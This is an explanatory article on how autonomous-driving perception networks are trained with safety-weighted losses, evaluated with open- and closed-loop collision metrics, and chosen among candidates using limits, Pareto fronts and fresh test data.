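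The 2024 figures also come from the best of ten runs, which favours whichever loss varies more from run to run. For pedestrians, the same score fell from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suggest that this is because pedestrians are small and the data contain fewer of them (4,487, against 28,742 cars). Size would matter because a pedestrian's near and far sides are so close together that EC-IoU hardly differs from IoU.

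### Fewer collisions in recorded scenes

Liao and colleagues also tested whether better boxes lead to better plans. They used SparseDrive, an end-to-end network, meaning that one network learns detection, prediction and planning together. They added an EC-IoU term to its detection loss and left everything else unchanged. Each row is the average of ten training runs:

| Loss | NDS | IoU | EC-IoU | Tracking accuracy | Collision rate |
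|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 43.97 | 42.46 | 36.97 | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, exponent 2 | 51.68 | 43.67 | 43.15 | 36.47 | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, exponent 4 | 51.46 | 43.51 | 43.25 | 36.23 | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30%, while NDS, IoU and tracking all became slightly worse. A developer who chose by NDS would have kept the original network. A larger exponent was also associated with fewer collisions and a higher EC-IoU, which is some evidence that the ego-centric weights themselves had an effect.

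The collision rate is calculated from recorded data, not from closed-loop driving. An evaluator checks whether the path the network plans for the next few seconds overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. Overlaps are rare. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples, so a fall from 0.111% to 0.078% means about two fewer collisions per trained network. *SparseDrive* (2024) reports a rate of 0.06% for a larger version of the network that had no safety term.

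*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) criticizes this kind of test because the vehicle and other road users do not interact. It also shows that the usual calculation ignores changes in the vehicle's heading, so it misses some collisions and reports others that would not happen. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) applies the calculation to the paths that human drivers drove. On a grid with 0.6 m cells, 3.0% of the validation samples counted as collisions, although the recording vehicle had hit nothing.

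Comparing the outlines of the vehicles directly avoids the grid error, but the other vehicles still don't react to the planned path. If the path would have made another driver brake, that driver carries on as recorded. Errors also never build up, because each sample starts from the position that the human driver reached, even if the network planned badly in the previous sample.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends the test. It argues that recorded data can still be informative and attributes the problems to the choice of test scenes and metrics. It adds that the test is fast, which helps during development. Speed is a fair reason to use the test to weed out bad ideas, but two collisions in 6,019 samples are too few to establish that a training method makes driving safer.

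Some developers now apply safety terms to the planned path. The loss in *SafeDrive* (2026) combines terms for detection, mapping and imitation of expert drivers with terms that train the network to predict whether a path would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or let the time to collision fall too low. Such terms can respond to a bad path even when every bounding box is accurate. They also give developers more weights to set, and the *SafeDrive* loss has six.

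### Better scores without safer driving

Training a network on a metric favors the easiest way to raise the score, which may have little to do with safety. With IoGT, the network can enlarge its boxes, and with a heavier weight on critical pedestrians, it can report more false detections near the vehicle. If a developer then scores the network on the same metric, a high score confirms that the training worked as designed but doesn't show that the network is safer.

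This objection partly applies to the EC-IoU results for PGD and PETR. NDS-USC has a different formula from the loss, but both reward boxes that err towards the vehicle. Suppose every object is a car 8 to 12 m ahead, and a detector places half of its boxes 20 cm too near and half 20 cm too far away. Subtracting 20 cm from every predicted distance would leave NDS unchanged, because the average position error would still be 20 cm. NDS-USC would rise by about 1.8 points, more than PGD or PETR gained from six epochs of training. Moving the boxes might be a sensible precaution, but it requires no training, so developers should try it before fine-tuning.

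It is better to judge the network on a measure that was not used to train it, preferably collisions in a closed-loop test. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) show how much the choice of measure can matter. They rebuilt ordinary nuScenes recordings in 3D, sent one of the vehicles in each scene onto a collision course, and paired the scene with a path that avoids the collision. They then fine-tuned SparseDrive and UniAD, another end-to-end network, on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones.

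They kept the detection parts of both networks fixed, so the experiment concerns planning rather than perception. But it includes the same kind of recorded collision rate that Liao and colleagues used, along with a closed-loop test on NeuroNCAP, a separate benchmark of staged collision courses. Each cell gives the collision rate before and after fine-tuning:

| Network | Recorded nuScenes scenes, 3 s ahead | New dangerous scenes, 3 s ahead, open loop | NeuroNCAP, closed loop |
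|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.23%, 0.34% | 10.82%, 7.69% | 52.7%, 28.2% |
| UniAD | 1.01%, 0.96% | 9.64%, 3.63% | 66.7%, 65.2% |

Fine-tuning appears to have made SparseDrive more dangerous on the recorded nuScenes scenes, but it almost halved collisions in closed-loop driving. UniAD improved more than SparseDrive on the dangerous scenes resembling its training data, but hardly improved in closed-loop driving. The fall in the collision rate on recorded scenes from 0.111% to 0.078% is therefore weak evidence of how the EC-IoU version of SparseDrive would drive on a road.

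The closed-loop figure for SparseDrive may be too favourable. Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs and reported the network from the second, which had the best closed-loop performance. Since they used the benchmark to pick the network, it was no longer an independent test. The decline after the second epoch also suggests that a network can have too much safety training. NeuroNCAP contains only scenes in which the vehicle must react, so it would not reveal a network that had learned to brake or swerve without reason. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, the average distance between SparseDrive's planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's grew from 0.95 to 1.62 m.

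A similar closed-loop test of the SparseDrive networks trained with and without EC-IoU would be more useful than further scores on recorded data. Theocharous and colleagues used 2,000 runs per network. If the runs were independent, they could distinguish collision rates about 3 percentage points apart. But the runs are 100 variations of each of 20 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger.

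## Choosing an architecture and a checkpoint with safety metrics

Developers who try several architectures, losses and stopping points must choose one network for the vehicle from many candidates. For example, four architectures, trained five times each with ten saved checkpoints per run, give 200 candidates. Developers can pick the one with the highest mAP without checking how often it misses a pedestrian within braking distance.

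### From many candidates to one

A selection that takes safety into account could go like this:

1. Set a confidence threshold for each candidate, using data kept for that purpose.
2. With that threshold, measure accuracy, critical misses, false alarms and processing time on the computer that the vehicle will carry.
3. Discard every candidate that breaks a limit.
4. Compare the rest.
5. Test the winner on data that played no part in training it or choosing it.

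Each network needs its own confidence threshold before the candidates are compared, because a confidence of 0.3 can mean something different for each network. One fair method is to lower each candidate's threshold until its false alarms reach the highest tolerable rate, then compare how many critical objects each candidate still misses.

Processing time depends on the hardware, and accuracy can too. Engineers often reduce the numerical precision of a network's weights so that it runs fast enough in a car. This can change its detections, so they should test the reduced-precision version. They should also measure the processing time of the slowest frames, not just the average. If a camera delivers 20 images a second, a network that usually takes 45 ms but occasionally takes 120 ms will sometimes fall two images behind.

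Closed-loop tests are too slow for a long list of candidates. At the speeds that Schreier and colleagues reported, developers could score 200 candidates with open-loop tests in about 13 hours, then spend nine days running closed-loop tests on the best three.

### How the decision rule picks the winner

Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | mAP | Critical objects missed | False emergency braking | Processing time |
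|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 2.0% | 0.1 per hour | 60 ms |
| B | 0.58 | 0.8% | 0.3 per hour | 45 ms |
| C | 0.55 | 0.6% | 2.0 per hour | 40 ms |

A developer would pick A for the highest mAP or C for the fewest critical misses. If the limits are 1% for critical misses, 0.5 per hour for false emergency braking and 50 ms for processing time, only B meets all three.

Any of them can win under a weighted sum, depending on the weight. Suppose the score is the mAP in per cent, minus the false braking rate, minus $a$ times the percentage of critical misses. A wins if $a$ is below 3.5, B wins if it is between 3.5 and 23.5, and C wins above that. The table gives no basis for choosing $a$, and a developer who already has a favourite can easily find a value that makes it win.

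Weights are easier to defend if they represent harm. Suppose a critical situation arises once every ten hours of driving, and missing the object is $H$ times as harmful as braking hard for nothing. The expected harm per hour, in units of one needless emergency stop, is then

$$A: 0.002H + 0.1 \qquad B: 0.0008H + 0.3 \qquad C: 0.0006H + 2.0$$

A is best if $H$ is below about 167, and C is best only if one missed object is worse than 8,500 needless emergency stops. People can at least debate such a number. The calculation doesn't include mAP, because a low mAP is harmful only through the errors that produce it.

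With hard limits, good scores elsewhere cannot make up for dangerous misses. Hard limits suit processing time particularly well. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels only 21 cm in the 15 ms that separates A and B, but a network that takes 60 ms per image cannot keep up with a camera that delivers one every 50 ms. The limits should come from the vehicle's hazards, as the stopping-distance limits do, because a limit chosen after seeing the results can favour any candidate.

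Limits also separate candidates that no practical test could tell apart, passing one that misses 0.99% of critical objects and failing one that misses 1.01%. A may be failing because of its threshold. If lowering it brought critical misses down to 0.9% and raised false braking to 0.4 per hour, A would exceed only the time limit, a problem engineers might be able to fix.

Developers can also narrow the choice without setting weights or limits, by discarding every dominated candidate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the non-dominated set, or Pareto front. Developers would discard a candidate D with an mAP of 0.57, 0.9% critical misses, 0.4 false stops per hour and 50 ms, because B is better on every measure. They would keep A, B and C, since each is better than the others on at least one measure.

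Removing dominated candidates discards fewer of them as the number of measures grows. If the rankings of 20 candidates were unrelated across measures, an average of 3.6 candidates would remain with two measures and 11 with four. Real measures are usually related, so fewer would remain, but developers would still have to choose among them. Developers could reasonably apply the limits first, then remove dominated candidates, and choose from the rest by expected harm.

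### Nine detectors on nuScenes

In their 2026 article, Liao and colleagues used safety scores to compare existing detectors, much as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did when they re-ranked nine detectors by criticality. Liao and colleagues scored public checkpoints of nine models by mAP, NDS and mAUSC, which measures how well the matched boxes cover the objects without lying too far away. Four of the models use only cameras, and five use lidar alone or lidar with cameras.

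PGD and BEVFusion did well on the standard scores but less well on mAUSC. Both build on older detectors in the same benchmark. PGD improves the depth estimates of FCOS3D, and BEVFusion adds camera images to the lidar detector CenterPoint. These results suggest that an upgrade with a higher mAP may not be safer. The standard measures of box quality penalized the camera detectors much more than mAUSC did, because mAUSC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near.

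Liao and colleagues show the nine results in a chart. They print exact scores only for PGD and PETR, the two detectors they fine-tuned. With the EC-IoU loss and an exponent of 2, the two detectors rank differently depending on the score. The mAUSC values below follow from the other two columns:

| Detector | NDS | mAUSC | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.87 | 81.7 | 65.28 |
| PETR | 52.40 | 77.0 | 64.68 |

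PETR leads PGD by 3.5 points on NDS but trails it by 4.7 on mAUSC. NDS-USC, the average of the two metrics, puts PGD slightly ahead. That ranking depends on weighting them equally, and PETR would win if NDS counted for more than 57% of the total.

The benchmark compares one public checkpoint per model, so a difference between two models could come from the architecture, the training recipe, or chance variation in training. The benchmark also leaves out processing time and the number of critical misses. A developer can use it to identify possible problems with a candidate, but can't choose a model from it alone.

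### Four pedestrian detectors, trained eleven times each

A smaller comparison better shows how much luck affects the results. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) trained four designs of pedestrian detector 11 times each. Two designs use the ResNet-50 backbone but combine its features with different layers, CSP and FPN. The other two use DLA-34 and HRNet as their backbones.

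The standard score for pedestrian detection is the log-average miss rate. It is the geometric mean of the miss rate $MR$ at nine confidence thresholds $c_i$, chosen so that the number of false detections per image goes from 0.01 to 1:

$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \ln MR(c_i)\right)$$

A lower score is better. Researchers usually calculate the score on the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Most of these pedestrians are far away.

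Feifel and colleagues sorted the pedestrians into five categories: foreground, background, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, and hidden by both. Foreground pedestrians are clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall, which corresponds to an adult within 22 m. The researchers derived this distance from emergency braking at 30 km/h on a slippery road, allowing 0.4 s for processing and 6 m for the car's front end and a safety margin. The validation set has 348 pedestrians in the foreground and 1,269 in the background.

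They also divided the false detections. Some are boxes of the wrong size around a real pedestrian, and some are boxes slightly out of place. The rest are ghosts, which have nothing to do with any pedestrian and are the most likely to disrupt driving. The filtered miss rate is the same geometric mean, restricted to one category of pedestrian. A stricter version counts only ghosts when it sets the nine thresholds. These are the results in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the averages over 11 runs:

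| Design | Standard score, best run | Standard score, average | Foreground, all false detections | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with FPN | 10.9 | 11.6 (11.2–12.1) | 4.5 (4.2–4.9) | 1.9 (1.2–2.5) |
| ResNet-50 with CSP | 10.6 | 11.0 (10.7–11.3) | 5.2 (4.8–5.5) | 2.2 (1.9–2.4) |
| DLA-34 | 9.6 | 10.5 (10.1–10.8) | 4.7 (4.2–5.2) | 2.8 (2.5–3.1) |
| HRNet | 8.8 | 9.1 (9.0–9.2) | 3.8 (3.2–4.4) | 1.6 (1.2–2.0) |

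HRNet has the best average in every column, so the standard score and the safety metrics would lead a developer to the same design. If HRNet is too slow for the car, the standard score would favour DLA-34, which has the worst result for foreground pedestrians when only ghosts count. The FPN design comes second on that measure, although it is last on the standard score.

These intervals reflect random variation in training but not in the selection of test data. All 44 networks were tested on the same 348 foreground pedestrians, and one percentage point of miss rate is about three and a half people. The geometric mean is also unstable with so few pedestrians. If a detector misses nobody at one of the nine thresholds, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, so the program has to substitute a small number. If the miss rate were 4% at the other eight thresholds, the score would be 2.7% with a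 substitute of 0.1%, and 0.4% with a substitute of one in ten billion.

The foreground definition also leaves out some nearby pedestrians. A child 1.2 m tall is at least 190 pixels tall in the image only within about 16 m, so the evaluation counts a child 20 m away as background. It puts a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van in an occlusion category, even at 10 m.

### A threshold that keeps every nearby pedestrian

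A vehicle runs its network at a single threshold, so Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest threshold at which each network still misses the fewest foreground pedestrians. They treat this value as an upper bound because raising the threshold further makes the network miss at least one more foreground pedestrian, while lowering it cannot add any misses.

At this threshold, 37 of the 44 networks missed no pedestrians. The other seven each missed one of the 348 pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01, the lowest in the study. The bound was 0.08 for the HRNet network with the best standard score and 0.24 for one of the FPN networks. If a developer used a threshold of 0.2 for both, the FPN network would miss no additional pedestrians, but the HRNet network would miss at least one nearby pedestrian that it would have found at a lower threshold. The bound also varied greatly between runs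 of the same design, so each network needs its own bound.

Such a low threshold produces ghosts. The lowest rate at the bound was 0.48 per image, from an FPN network. At ten images a second, that is nearly five ghosts a second, which would be tolerable only with a good tracker. A network's standard score did not predict how many ghosts it would produce at the bound.

Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero misses among 348 pedestrians would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.9%. The researchers chose the threshold to fit these same pedestrians, so the uncertainty is greater.

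Feifel and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest standard score from each training run, though they point out that this choice has little to do with nearby pedestrians. Choosing by the foreground score would be noisy, because successive checkpoints may differ by only one or two people. Developers could shortlist checkpoints by the standard score, which is calculated from more pedestrians, and then choose the one with the fewest critical misses on a larger set.

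### The luckiest of 20 candidates

Choosing the best of many test results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all truly miss 1% of critical objects, and developers test each on 1,000 independently drawn ones. On average, a candidate misses ten. Some miss 13 and some miss six, purely by chance, and the developers pick the lowest. The expected result of the winner depends on how many candidates there are:

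| Candidates | Average result of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.65% |
| 20 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 0.31% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% |

Statisticians call this selection bias, and it can make a hard limit useless. If the limit were 0.5%, each of the 20 candidates would have a 7% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of them passed would be 75%. The developers would then have a network that passed the test but misses twice as many critical objects as they allow.

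More test data reduces the bias. With 10,000 critical objects per candidate, the best of 20 would show about 0.82%. In practice, developers usually test all candidates on the same objects, so the candidates' results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be about half as large. But an easy test set will still make all 20 look better than they are.

### Fresh data, paired tests and repeated training

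The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on data that nobody has used. In the example above, a network that truly misses 1% has only a 7% chance of passing the 0.5% limit a second time. The new data works this way only once, because if the winner fails and the developers test the runner-up and then others on the same data, they are selecting again. They should decide beforehand how many candidates they will test, and get new data once they reach that number.

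The final test also has to be large enough to confirm that B meets the limits. If B misses 8 of 1,000 fresh critical objects, its true miss rate could still be 1.4%, above the 1% limit. At a measured miss rate of 0.8%, confirming that limit with 95% confidence would take about 6,700 objects. Confirming the limit on false braking would take roughly 40 hours of driving if B made 12 false stops in that time.

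Developers should compare two candidates on the same objects and count only those that one candidate misses and the other detects. Suppose B misses 8 of 1,000 critical objects and C misses 6, and five of these are the same. B alone misses three and C alone misses one. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, so there is no reason to call C safer. Suppose A misses 20 of the same 1,000 objects. If B detects 14 of those 20, and B misses two that A detects, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 200 comparisons.

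Testing both networks on the same objects takes much less data than using separate test sets, because objects that both find, or both miss, add no noise to the comparison. If the pattern of misses stayed the same, B and C would need about 4,000 shared objects for the expected difference between them to be twice its random error, compared with about 14,000 each if they were tested on separate sets.

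Neither remedy accounts for random variation between training runs. Judging by the intervals that Feifel and colleagues published, two runs of the DLA-34 design typically differ by more than its average lead over the CSP design. If a team trained each design once, the CSP network would come out ahead nearly one time in four. Comparing the best run of one design with the average of another can also mislead. The best FPN run, at 10.9%, beats the CSP average of 11.0%, although FPN is the worse design on this metric.

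For a single release, only the test results of the chosen checkpoint count, because the vehicle runs that one set of weights. A team that will retrain the network on new data every few months is choosing an architecture and a training recipe, so the average and spread of results over several training runs matter more.

### Verification results as a basis for choosing

A candidate can also win under one set of conditions and lose under another. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, compare networks by how much haze, blur or change of contrast they can withstand. To add haze, they mix each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$:

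$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

The image is clear at an $\varepsilon$ of 0 and a single uniform colour at 1. For each image, the program searches for the level at which the network first gets the answer wrong. It tries 0.5, then keeps halving the search interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. Collecting these levels for all images gives a curve of accuracy against haze for each network.

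Six networks that read speed limit signs ranked differently on clear and degraded images. The most accurate on clear images, 3A, was right on 98.8% of them, and the next, 3B, on 98.4%, a difference of about 16 signs in a test set of 4,110. 3A stayed ahead in light and moderate haze, but 3B was better once the haze level $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 0.7, and also when the contrast changed. Among the four simpler networks, the one with the best score on clear images got worse so quickly that others overtook it with even a little haze.

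Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle able to measure haze could switch between networks. Both networks would have to pass the safety limits, and the vehicle would need a reliable haze sensor. Whether the crossover at 0.7 matters depends on how often the vehicle meets haze that thick. The curves can also be misleading. One type of sign appeared almost unaffected by haze because both networks happened to classify a blank image as that sign.

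Testing a network at selected haze levels cannot rule out errors at the levels in between. For two of the smallest networks, Paterson and colleagues therefore also used a program that can prove there are no such errors. On all 30 images they checked, the proofs and the tests gave the same haze limit. The proofs also showed that, for one image, network 1B could withstand pixel changes three times as large as 1A could, but 1A could withstand more haze. A developer worried about fog could therefore pick the wrong network by comparing robustness to small pixel changes.

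All of these networks classify small images that already contain a sign. The accuracy curves count all errors equally, so classifying a 30 km/h sign as 120 km/h counts the same as classifying a 100 km/h sign as 120 km/h.

### Choosing the controller around the network

Sometimes developers can't change the network but can change how the vehicle uses it. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use verification results to design a controller for a given network. In one example, a robot travels between waypoints while another machine moves nearby. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait.

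They first apply a check to every prediction, such as whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Then they count errors separately for predictions that pass the check and predictions that fail it. The shares below follow from their published counts for 49,000 test cases:

| Prediction | Check | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Passed | 25,275 | 0.7% |
| No collision | Failed | 8,924 | 4.0% |
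| Collision | Passed | 3,568 | 35% |
| Collision | Failed | 11,233 | 75% |

A controller that uses the check can drive on after a confident "no collision" and be more careful after an unconfident one. Calinescu and colleagues put these error rates into a probabilistic model of the journey. They tried every combination of waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1 and discarded those with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey. From the rest, they kept the Pareto front for collision risk and travel time. These are the same steps as for A, B and C, a hard limit followed by a Pareto front, but applied to controllers.

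In simulation, controllers that used two checks came closest to what perfect perception would allow, and controllers without any check did worst. Adding a check provably never makes the best available controller worse, provided that the test data are representative, because the method learns to ignore a useless check. Another example is a controller that keeps drivers of partly automated cars attentive.

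Developers could run this calculation for every candidate network and compare the resulting journeys instead of the networks' scores. As with runtime monitors, a network that makes more errors might be the better choice if the check catches most of them. The calculation can also save effort by showing when no controller meets the requirements even with perfect perception, in which case no candidate network will help.

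The model assumes that a second look gives a fresh chance of a correct prediction. If the robot waits and the network gets the same unusual object wrong again, the real risk is higher than the calculated one.

### Letting a program search for architectures

The studies so far compared networks that people had designed. In neural architecture search, a program varies the number, size and connections of the layers, trains each version, often only briefly, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Developers can include safety in the search by adding critical misses or performance in fog to the score, or by rejecting any version that breaks a safety limit. The choice of backbone made a large difference to robustness in SemSegBench and DetecBench, so this kind of search can probably improve robustness too.

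But a search makes the problems of selection worse. Driving 1,000 versions in a closed loop, at three days each, would take more than eight years on one graphics card, so the program has to rely on a quick open-loop metric. Like training on a metric, the search can then produce networks that score well by exploiting the metric's weaknesses, such as USC's tolerance for boxes that are much too near. Also, if all 1,000 candidates truly missed 1% of critical objects, the winner would appear to miss only 0.16%. Developers who search this way need a large final test that is not used in the search, and they should retrain the winner fully before using it.

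### Selection in the AMLAS guidance

Most of the safeguards above also appear in the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out how developers can build a safety case for a machine-learning component. One stage of the method covers choosing a network.

Developers create several candidate networks from the development data by varying the training settings, and test each one on internal test data that wasn't used to create it. If no candidate meets the safety requirements, they go back to collect better data or revise the requirements. If several do, they choose the one that best balances the conflicting requirements. The guidance describes the possible answers as lying on a Pareto front and leaves the trade-off to the developers. In its example, five networks all reach the minimum accuracy for each of ten kinds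 of object, but each is best at a different kind. The right choice may depend on whether the vehicle drives in the country or in a city.

The developers have to log their decisions, including why they chose a particular threshold. A reader could also see from the log how many candidates the developers tried, and would need that number to judge the selected candidate's score.

Developers may create and test models over many rounds, which introduces selection bias into the internal test results. AMLAS therefore requires a separate verification stage, using data the development team has never seen. The more critical the component, the more independent the verification should be, up to using a separate team or organisation. The guidance doesn't specify how many critical objects the verification data should contain, so a developer could follow every step and still use too small a test.

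*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, describes the method and discusses its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies the method to a pedestrian emergency brake for country roads and works through all 34 required documents. But that system exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real vehicle.

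There is little evidence here that carmakers choose their networks this way. Liao and colleagues compared public checkpoints, and Paterson and colleagues used small sign classifiers. Feifel and colleagues, some of whom worked at the carmaker Stellantis, trained their networks for a research project. None of these studies reports how a company picked the network for a production vehicle, and guidance for developers doesn't record what they did either. A development log from a real vehicle, with the scores of the rejected candidates, would be much better evidence.
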